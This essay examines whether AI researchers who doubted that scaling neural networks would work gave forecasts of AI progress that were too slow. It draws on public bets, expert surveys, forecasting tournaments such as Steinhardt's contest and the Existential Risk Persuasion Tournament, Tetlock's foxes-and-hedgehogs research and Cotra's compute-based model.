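Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won, but denied that the result showed any general ability to combine parts into a whole. Companies can train their systems on prompts that have been public for three years. GPT-4o had not simply memorized the old prompts, though, since Marcus found it could also draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But it failed four times in a row when he asked for a new picture of five characters, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

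Two of Brooks's predictions bear on language models, and neither set an especially late date. He expected conversational agents that keep track of long-term context to reach the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and to be in use in 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged this too optimistic because language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. He also predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would become the next big thing between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He counts large language models as a success for this prediction, though he admits that in 2018 he had no idea what the next big thing would be. The timing was good, but large language models are themselves a product of deep learning, so for anyone who regards them as scaled-up deep learning, the prediction is unfulfilled so far.

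### Dates for AGI

Marcus's clearest success came against Musk. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, citing how fast companies were adding computing hardware. Marcus publicly offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not take the bet, and 2025 ended without such a system. But someone who expected very rapid progress could still have agreed with Marcus that AI would not surpass every human within two years. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, had already challenged Musk's view that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, a forecast that is still open.

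Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did take a bet with Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
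- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If each cares only about money going to charities he picks, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage when his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 / 22,000), and for Marcus when it is below that. Marcus could therefore have accepted the bet even if he thought he would probably lose. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

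For Brundage to win, AI has to do eight of the tasks, including at least one of the three prize-level ones. If it is certain to do the other seven, and the three are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 55% for the chance of at least one success to reach 91% (1 − 0.45³ ≈ 0.91). In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

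The bet is still open, and its judges have broad discretion. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in computer-checkable form, which makes the task about proofs look much easier than it did in 2024. The discovery task requires "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that a gifted mathematician had guided the AI for months. The outcome of the bet could depend on how much human guidance the judges allow.

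Among the believers, Legg made by far the earliest forecast relative to the opinion of his day. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he forecast human-level AGI using a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. He had long argued that growth in computing power would make AGI possible. Five years later, the aggregate forecast in the first AI Impacts survey was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. Legg's date may still prove too early, since researchers do not agree that AGI has arrived.

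Hinton had much more faith in neural networks than most of his colleagues did, yet he expected AGI much later than Legg did. In 2023 he told the New York Times that he had until recently thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That is close to the aggregate date of 2060 in the 2022 survey. His estimate does not qualify for the table because he reported it after he had changed his mind. It is consistent with a 2017 interview in which he said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. He thought some neural network would work but was not sure that scaling the existing ones would be enough.

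LeCun, by contrast, said that large language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*. In the same interview he said that a different kind of system might reach human-level intelligence in about ten years, an earlier date than Hinton had expected for most of his career.

### Do later systems count as scaled-up existing methods?

Doubters can reasonably reply that progress has not refuted them, because the leading models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers still train a large network to predict text, but they then train it further with human feedback and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. They also let it reason at length before answering, search for information, run code and check proofs. If these additions were essential, the doubters may have been right that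 scaling alone was insufficient.

Marcus made this argument in 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as computer code. In May 2026 he called the use of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years (Marcus, 2026). Sutton disagrees. He told Nature that his bitter lesson still applies and that adding a hand-made symbolic part is "probably a mistake". In the same article, LeCun, another doubter, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, so even if the new tools vindicate Marcus, they do not vindicate every doubter.

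Part of the disagreement is about what counts as scaling. In his essay, Sutton recommended general methods that can use more computation, including both search and learning. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning fit that description well, and much better than they fit the narrower claim that a larger text predictor would be enough. Tools are the hardest to classify, because people wrote the rules of Python and the proof checker Lean, but the model learns when and how to use them.

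We can score a forecast without settling this, as long as we check whether it specified a method. If someone said that one kind of system would never do a task, success by a different kind does not prove them wrong. But if they said that no AI would do it by a certain date, the method doesn't matter.

LeCun's prediction was about models trained on text. GPT-4 had also learned from images and human feedback, so he has a technical defence, though nobody has shown that the images made the difference. His later claims are harder to refute. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, from 2024, he says that the type of language model then in use will not acquire the intuitive physics people use to drive a car or load a dishwasher. Driverless taxis do not refute this, because Waymo did not build its cars by training a model on text alone.

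GPT-4o, which won the bet for Alexander, produces images within the language model itself, while DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 used a separate technique called diffusion. Vitor cannot contest the bet on those grounds, because it covered the best image generator of any kind. But the result does not fully support Alexander's account of how progress would happen, because he had expected a bigger but otherwise similar system to win.

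Marcus's case is mixed. He was calling for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning long before GPT-3, so he did not invent the reply after the fact. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (September 2022), he wrote that when he said AI had hit a wall, he meant above all compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. He had also argued, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that what matters is whether a general type of failure persists, not whether a model still fails on the exact prompts he published. This is fair, but then fixing any number of his examples would not count against him unless he says in advance what would. He does say so in his bets, which cover any AI system, so he could not attribute a loss to the added tools.

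Alexander's retests of the GPT prompts have a related weakness. He described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but by 2022 OpenAI had also trained its models to follow instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from that training, which is the kind of addition the doubters have in mind.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) accepted that bigger models would keep getting better at predicting text, but doubted that this would make them smarter at a useful rate. The post predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal" and remain weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of" their progress there. By November 2026, a model descended from that line of research had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This does not strictly refute nost, who was writing about models that differ only in size. In *Complementary remarks from Gary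 Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) raises a similar possibility about other recent AI mathematics, which he says might be a step towards AGI or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. But the post would have badly misled a reader in 2021 who wanted to know what language models would soon be doing in mathematics. Because developers were free to add whatever worked, a sound argument about scaling alone could still lead to a forecast that was far too low.

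### How much weight can these cases bear?

These public predictions are weak evidence about researchers in general. People often become famous as doubters or believers because they make bold claims, and few reporters write about a researcher who expects moderate progress. The sixteen predictions in the table come from only nine people, and Marcus and Brooks made half of them. One person's predictions also tend to share strengths and mistakes, so the sixteen are not independent tests.

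Memorable errors also get quoted more often than ordinary successes. In *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a forum user asks for examples and can name only the one about radiologists. The people who collect such errors often take a side in the argument. Aschenbrenner used sceptics' failures to support his case for trusting trends, and Alexander used Marcus's failures. Marcus says nearly all of his own predictions about neural networks since 2001 have held true. Brooks did more than most to avoid this problem by publishing his whole list of predictions in advance, but he also grades them himself.

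Successful predictions need the same caution. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admits that he was wrong. He notes that the few people who foresaw recent progress, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, also made other predictions so confident and precise that it seemed no sound method could have produced them. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened.

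## Does the doubt cause slow forecasts, or only accompany them?

If researchers who doubt scaling do give later dates, their doubt might be the reason, but the pattern could also come from a general feeling that progress is slow, some feature of their backgrounds, or loyalty to a camp. These explanations imply different patterns in the data, and existing studies allow a rough test of some of the explanations.

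### Four explanations

Doubt about scaling would cause a slow forecast if a researcher thought that networks trained on text can't learn to reason, concluded that someone must first invent another method, and added the years the invention might take. If doubt works this way, doubters' forecasts should be too late mainly for tasks they think networks can't do, and should change when their view of scaling does. The 2016 survey partly fits the first prediction, since its forecasts were too late for language but too early for games and robotics. The second prediction is almost untested. Field's reading experiment might have changed some people's views, but it was small and did not ask for dates.

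A general sense that progress is slow could produce both the doubt about scaling and the slow forecasts. Someone who has watched several AI booms end in disappointment may expect scaling to stall and everything else to take a long time too. Such a person should give late dates even for things unrelated to scaling. Brooks fits this description, because he was as cautious about electric cars as about robots.

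A third factor might instead influence both answers, such as a researcher's subfield, employer or country, or whether they have used powerful models before their release. If so, the link should shrink or disappear among people with the same background. Field's survey gives this some support, since the apparent link there came almost entirely from a few AI safety researchers, who probably differ from academics in many other ways.

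The background traits recorded in surveys probably can't explain much of the link between doubt and slow forecasts. If a trait is the only thing connecting two answers, their correlation is roughly the product of the trait's correlations with each. No demographic trait in the 2022 NLP survey correlated with any answer more strongly than 0.25. A trait that correlated 0.25 with both doubt and forecast dates would produce a correlation of only about 0.06 between them. To produce a correlation of 0.30, it would need to correlate about 0.55 with each. Several traits together could explain more, and none of the surveys recorded early access to models.

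Finally, researchers' answers about scaling and about timelines may both express allegiance to a group. According to Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people often make predictions to affiliate with an ideology or signal authority, and he recommends bets as a remedy. Michael and colleagues suspected some signalling in their own survey. If allegiance matters most, doubters and believers should disagree widely in public statements and on vague, distant questions, but less when they bet money on a narrow one. Nobody appears to have asked the same AI researchers for dates with and without money at stake, and the public bets involve too few people to test this.

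### Political experts with one big theory

The best evidence that a theory can make forecasts worse comes from outside AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts from people whose work involved political or economic prediction, such as economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He asked them, for example, whether inflation would rise or whether war would break out in Korea. By the time he gave his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), he had analysed 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts.

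Tetlock borrowed his main distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things and combine them case by case. He measured the difference with 13 statements. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists them with weights based on Tetlock's analysis. Agreeing that "parsimonious explanations of politics" are closer than many think moves a person 5 points towards the hedgehog end, and disliking questions that have many possible answers moves them 6. Being eager to hear a different opinion after making up one's mind moves them 5 points towards the fox end. Totals run from −54 for a complete hedgehog to +54 for a complete fox. The scale measures how people think rather than which theory they hold, so a Marxist and a libertarian could get the same score.

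*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book on the same blog, gives these accuracy scores, where higher is better and the average expert scores 0:

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extrapolating each case from its recent past | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.070 |

The best foxes' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%, and the most elaborate models' for an average of 47%. Education, experience, access to classified information and being on the political left or right made no significant difference to accuracy.

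Two of Tetlock's results suggest that hedgehogs forecast poorly partly because of their theories. Foxes forecast better in their own specialty than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse in theirs. If hedgehogs had merely been careless or badly informed, they should have done best in their own subject. Tetlock also asked experts to consider several alternative scenarios before they made a forecast. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores did not change, while foxes took unlikely scenarios too seriously and their scores got worse. Neither result comes from an experiment on theories, because Tetlock could not assign people to be hedgehogs.

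He also noticed that few experts whose forecasts failed said their theory had been wrong. Instead, they said that the event had almost happened, that they had made the right mistake, or that they would eventually be proved right. Both sides in the scaling debate can respond similarly. A believer in scaling whose predicted date has passed can say it will take another two years, and a doubter can attribute a model's success to whatever its developers added besides scale.

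Foxes and hedgehogs differed much less in a later and larger tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 political and economic events over two years. Participants rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs on a single question, and the rating did not significantly predict their accuracy. A seven-item test of active open-mindedness, the habit of weighing evidence without favouring one's own prior beliefs, did predict it, but the correlation was only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations were higher for intelligence and political knowledge (0.22 each) and for working in a team (0.30).

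One self-rating is a much cruder measure than 13 statements. The questions also stayed open for only 109 days on average, so attachment to a big theory probably had less chance to hurt forecasts than it would on questions about the next five years. Even so, Mellers and colleagues give a reason not to assume that such attachment always makes forecasts much worse.

### Why AI may be different

Tetlock's results on political forecasting supported two compatible pieces of advice, to distrust people with one big theory and to consider simply extrapolating the trend. In AI the two conflict, because the strong scaling hypothesis is a big theory that implies extrapolating the trend. Its supporters think that one simple principle explains most of the progress towards intelligence. Many of them would presumably score as hedgehogs on a version of Tetlock's questionnaire about AI. A doubter who thinks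 that intelligence needs neural networks, symbols, built-in knowledge and perhaps a body sounds more like a fox. But the believers' theory better predicted what language models would be able to do, even if their dates were often too early.

Tetlock's work is also about how accurate forecasts are, not whether they are too late. Hedgehogs wrongly predicted both a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, and optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. So a strong theory can make a forecast too early as easily as too late.

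Hedgehogs did sometimes get the most extreme predictions right, including civil war in Yugoslavia, but Tetlock says they also made many extreme predictions that failed. The success of scaling could be a similar case. Tetlock could compare hundreds of experts across many countries and events, but the growth of language models is one long episode, so we can't tell from it whether those who believed in scaling had a sound method or happened to hold the right theory.

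Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) reports the defence that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts, such as how a big stimulus would affect the economy. This defence applies well to people who doubt scaling, because they often make conditional claims about what would happen if developers only made networks larger. Nobody can score those claims directly, because developers also changed other things. Hanson thinks Tetlock's data give reason to question whether hedgehogs forecast as well as they say.

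### Careers, funding and access to models

NLP researchers' circumstances may have shaped their views of scaling. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers, about two-thirds of them academics, between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees described a cycle in which researchers rush to apply an important new method to one task after another. This work is easy and likely to succeed, but not very prestigious. Later, others earn more respect by looking for the method's flaws and for new directions.

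Several interviewees considered scaling easy, and one said it was "super simple" once you had the hardware. A minority thought more highly of it because they believed it produced surprising new abilities and took difficult engineering.

One interviewee called scaling "a reliable recipe" for getting more capabilities out of more resources, and also "a bad way to achieve our goals". In a survey, this person might well say that the field focuses too much on scaling and still give an early date for what scaling will achieve. Opinions like this one may partly explain why the 2022 survey found a correlation between that view and concern about industry's influence. Professional incentives can therefore make researchers hostile to scaling without leading them to forecast later dates.

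Funding influenced which methods had evidence behind them. Senior interviewees remembered "patient money" from DARPA, the US military's research agency, with no required results. One said that under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the agency wanted measurable improvement every year. Some regretted that ideas then went unfunded if they did not perform well immediately, and thought this had held back neural networks until 2011. Whatever their theory of language, researchers who trained in those years would have seen little evidence that neural networks worked.

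The pressure later reversed. By 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main archive of NLP research cited BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. One interviewee said that people who try to break with the dominant approach get bad reviews, which are "fatal these days". Another described colleagues from linguistics who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Such departures can shift the average opinion in a field even if nobody changes their mind.

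Access to computing power also divided researchers. Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought academics could no longer build the largest systems, and some worried about "an upper class of AI". Academics who can't train large models have a reason to hope that other methods will matter, while people at AI companies have a reason to hope that scaling is enough. Tal Linzen, who works at both New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that some participants in the scientific debate have a stake in a company that may be worth $50 billion. But these incentives do not seem to have affected forecast dates much. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia did not differ significantly in when they expected HLMI.

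Early access to a model may have mattered more than employment. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, several of whom described trying GPT-3 early. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tested it on the subjects of his students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to expose it as a party trick by asking it logic questions. After several attempts, he had to tell his group that it was much more than that.

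Sam Bowman's early evidence came instead from checking the results that researchers submitted to a leaderboard for language tasks. He noticed that more and more of the gains came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. He recalls that researchers at the time usually assumed transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-3, "aren't going to get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs". This is the clearest example in these interviews of doubt about scaling leading straight to an expectation of slow progress. Bowman came to expect powerful general systems because he had changed his mind about scale. Early exposure seems to have affected his forecast by removing his doubt, so in his case it is compatible with the idea that doubt affects forecasts.

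Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of how to process language. He says he just hadn't realized that such a model could do "amazing things" with enough training data. So he changed his expectations of the technology without changing his theory of language. Nazneen Rajani, then his student, discussed the original 2017 transformer paper in the reading group he ran. She remembers that he was unimpressed, while she and others thought it looked like a turning point.

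There is also evidence that researchers felt allegiance to a camp. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers people wanting to know whether you were "pro- or anti-LLM". Liam Dugan, a PhD student, said that anyone who wanted their research to last more than a few years more or less had to take a side, because the choice affected how they looked at problems. If he is right, joining a camp changes what people sincerely believe as well as what they say in public. Enthusiasts had loyalties too. When Yejin Choi published a paper in late 2023 showing that the latest GPT models were bad at multiplying three- and four-digit numbers, some people reacted as if she had "hurt their baby".

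These are memories, and the people Quanta Magazine interviewed already knew the outcome. They may remember their doubts as weaker, or their conversions as earlier, than they were. Neither set of interviews recorded the dates that people expected at the time.

### The fall in expected dates between 2022 and 2023

The sudden change in the AI Impacts surveys gives another way to compare the explanations. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93.

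Stable differences in background can't explain the fall, because few researchers change their country or subfield in a little over a year. Access to models changed when ChatGPT came out, but people could already pay to use GPT-3 before the 2022 survey, and the aggregate date for HLMI had barely moved by then. Access could explain the fall only if most researchers had not tried GPT-3, or if ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed them much more than GPT-3 had.

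Researchers' dates for narrow tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. If researchers had simply come to feel that everything was moving faster, those dates should have fallen in proportion. For a task that was ten years away in 2022, a 36% shorter wait would have brought the date forward by about two and a half years. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about general ability than about particular tasks. Losing a doubt about whether current methods could reach general ability would have this effect, since that doubt matters less for a task like folding laundry. A change in what it was respectable to say would also have this effect, because people can most easily express a mood when they answer a vague question about the distant future.

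A loss of doubt can explain the fall only if doubt declined, and no survey measured it in both 2022 and 2023. Doubt was still common in the later AAAI survey, although that survey used a different question and had different respondents. If doubt was about as common in 2023 as in 2022, it does not explain why the forecast dates were later in 2022. Researchers may instead have come to expect new methods sooner, as much more money and staff entered the field.

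The field moved its forecast by 13 years in about 15 months. That should not have happened if its dates depended on deep theoretical commitments, since Tetlock's hedgehogs held on to their theories after repeated failures. Either most researchers' commitments were weak, or they based their dates mainly on what they had recently seen. The second possibility fits the 2023 survey, in which an indirect estimate based on past progress in respondents' own research areas came fairly close to their direct forecast for HLMI.

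But AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time. The aggregate forecast would have fallen if most researchers had moved their dates moderately earlier, or if a minority had moved theirs several decades earlier while committed doubters kept theirs. Quanta Magazine found some doubters who reconsidered and others who did not. Dugan had dismissed people who thought scaling would lead to general intelligence until ChatGPT came out. Emily Bender, who had compared language models to an octopus in 2020, still believed in 2025 that chatbots were "a dead end", even though the field had turned to them.

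## Were forecasters without this doubt also too slow?

If people who had no theory against scaling also expected slow progress, doubt about scaling is probably not the main reason the field underpredicted progress. We can now score forecasts by many such people. Some were generalists, including superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments but usually don't work on AI. Others had studied scaling and expected a great deal from it. Most of these forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred, though some missed by much more than others.

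### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests) by the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best system scored 6.9% at the time. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

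| Benchmark | Date | Forecast in August 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% by January 2025 |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying deliberately altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The January 2025 figure comes from a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. In 2022 the scores on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges, which means they had given scores that high a chance of about 5% or less. But they overestimated the score on altered images.

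Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, had expected even less progress. The forecast of 52% by 2025 seemed "wild" to him when he first saw it. He suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the generalist forecasters, but no such researchers had registered forecasts.

The contestants may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members gave roughly a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, which a model reached in June 2022.

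Samotsvety's members did not think powerful AI was far away. In January 2023, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. They defined AGI as a system that can pass for a person when questioned by a skilled judge with access to experts. Their estimate may have been lower before the surprise on MATH, but the case suggests that people can take early AGI seriously and still badly underestimate progress on a particular test.

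Some forecasters learned quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was about right on both. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

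Steinhardt attributed the progress on MMLU mainly to scale. He thought much of the gain on MATH came from training a model to write its solutions in steps. The generalists had therefore underestimated how much both larger models and other improvements would help.

Crowds have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. As with the 2016 milestones, much of the error seems to come from language models and the abilities that grew out of them.

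### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger contest over four months in 2022. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other global risks made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them until 31 October. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results. Here, "domain experts" are people forecasting in their own field.

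| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster should give an average probability of about 50% to results at least as good as the actual ones. Both groups' averages were far below that. But there were only four results, and progress in language models drove all of them, so this is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

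The domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four results. This suggests that doubt about scaling did not cause these errors, since the people who best knew the arguments for that doubt should presumably have made the largest ones. However, experts who join a forecasting tournament may be unusually interested in AI progress, and few of them were AI specialists. Only nine gave a date for advanced AI.

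A general belief that technology moves slowly doesn't explain the errors well either, because forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

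At least one mistake came from missing the news, which forecasters can do without holding any theory of intelligence. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Google's model Minerva had reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, around the time first-stage forecasts were due. Steinhardt concluded that the superforecasters had failed to predict this result, and noted that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it.

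### What the forecasters wrote about scaling

In written summaries of their reasoning, seven of the nine teams Hadshar quotes raised the possibility that larger versions of existing systems would not be enough. One called current research "a dead end for AGI" and said something better than deep learning would be needed. Another wrote only that progress might falter if scaling could not produce general problem-solving.

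Some superforecasters apparently shared the doubt, so they are an imperfect comparison group. But a team could record an argument that few of its members accepted. One team thought there were probably bottlenecks that more computing power and data could not overcome, while also warning that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". These comments were also about AGI and catastrophes caused by AI, so they don't show why superforecasters gave low odds for MATH or the Olympiad.

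The teams also listed many reasons for late dates that have nothing to do with whether scaling works:

- earlier predictions of AGI had failed
- the last few percent of a problem often takes most of the work, as with driverless cars
- companies could not keep increasing their spending at the same rate
- governments might slow development deliberately
- a war, recession or other catastrophe might interrupt it

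The superforecasters' dates for general AI depended heavily on the question. Their median date was 2060 for "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve job-interview programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. Yet in a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, with AGI defined by FRI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree. About 26% of them gave AGI in this sense at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. A firm belief about scaling should have produced more consistent answers.

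### How people who relied on scaling reached slow answers

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues took scaling seriously enough to measure it when they introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They assumed that the score would rise by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in model size. On that assumption, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3 has.

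We can roughly reproduce the figure from their results for GPT-2. The version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% and the version with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. Each tenfold increase in size therefore added

(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(1.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.28 points

Getting from 6.9% to 40% would take 33.1 / 1.28 ≈ 26 tenfold increases, and 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 is about 10^35.

Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, passed 40% the following year. The line predicts about 10% for a model of that size. Google had built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model of the same size that scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because the researchers had trained GPT-2 on mathematics problems, while PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt. Still, the extrapolation was quite accurate about the effect of size alone.

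Most of the improvement came from techniques Google added to PaLM. Training it further on mathematical text and having it write out its reasoning raised the score to 33.6%. Having it solve each problem many times and choosing the most common answer raised the score further, to 50.3%.

Hendrycks and colleagues had written that if trends continued, "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". This doubt about scaling came from a measured trend rather than a theoretical commitment about what reasoning requires. The claim was conditional and had no date. It held up, but someone who used it to forecast AI's mathematical ability would have been badly wrong because the algorithmic improvements were easy to find.

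Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known forecast based on computing power in 2020. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation existing methods would need to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up or the amount that evolution needed to produce the brain. These differ enormously, so she spread her probability over a very wide range.
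2. Estimate how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
3. Forecast the price of computing and how much a developer would be willing to spend on it.
4. For each year, calculate the probability that a developer could afford enough computation.

The model gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought these were probably too high for the near future, because data or testing might hold developers back, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. She used the model as a rough guide to the decades in between, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

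Cotra's method assumes that enough computation will work, so her date came largely from the possibility that the necessary computation would stay unaffordable for decades, not from doubt about scaling. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought that a model able to speed up AI research would be enough. A ten-year change in two years suggests that she thought her first date was too late, but nobody can score either date yet because AI has not had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

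FRI put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model and left her estimate of the required computation unchanged. The chance that a developer could afford the computation by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2080, so the difference must come from slower forecasts for other inputs, such as spending. One team argued that if the recent trend continued, training a single system would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. Hadshar warns that the model's output doesn't represent what the superforecasters believed, but it shows how someone could accept Cotra's view of scaling and still arrive at a much later date.

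Sarma and colleagues report that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. If doubt about scaling had been the main reason forecasts were too slow, the models, which assume scaling works, should have needed much less correction.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 most forecasters had seen what language models could do, but they still underestimated them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months.

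Many of these forecasts come from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month, LEAP surveys 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people at AI companies and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One of its questions is about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

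| Question | Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
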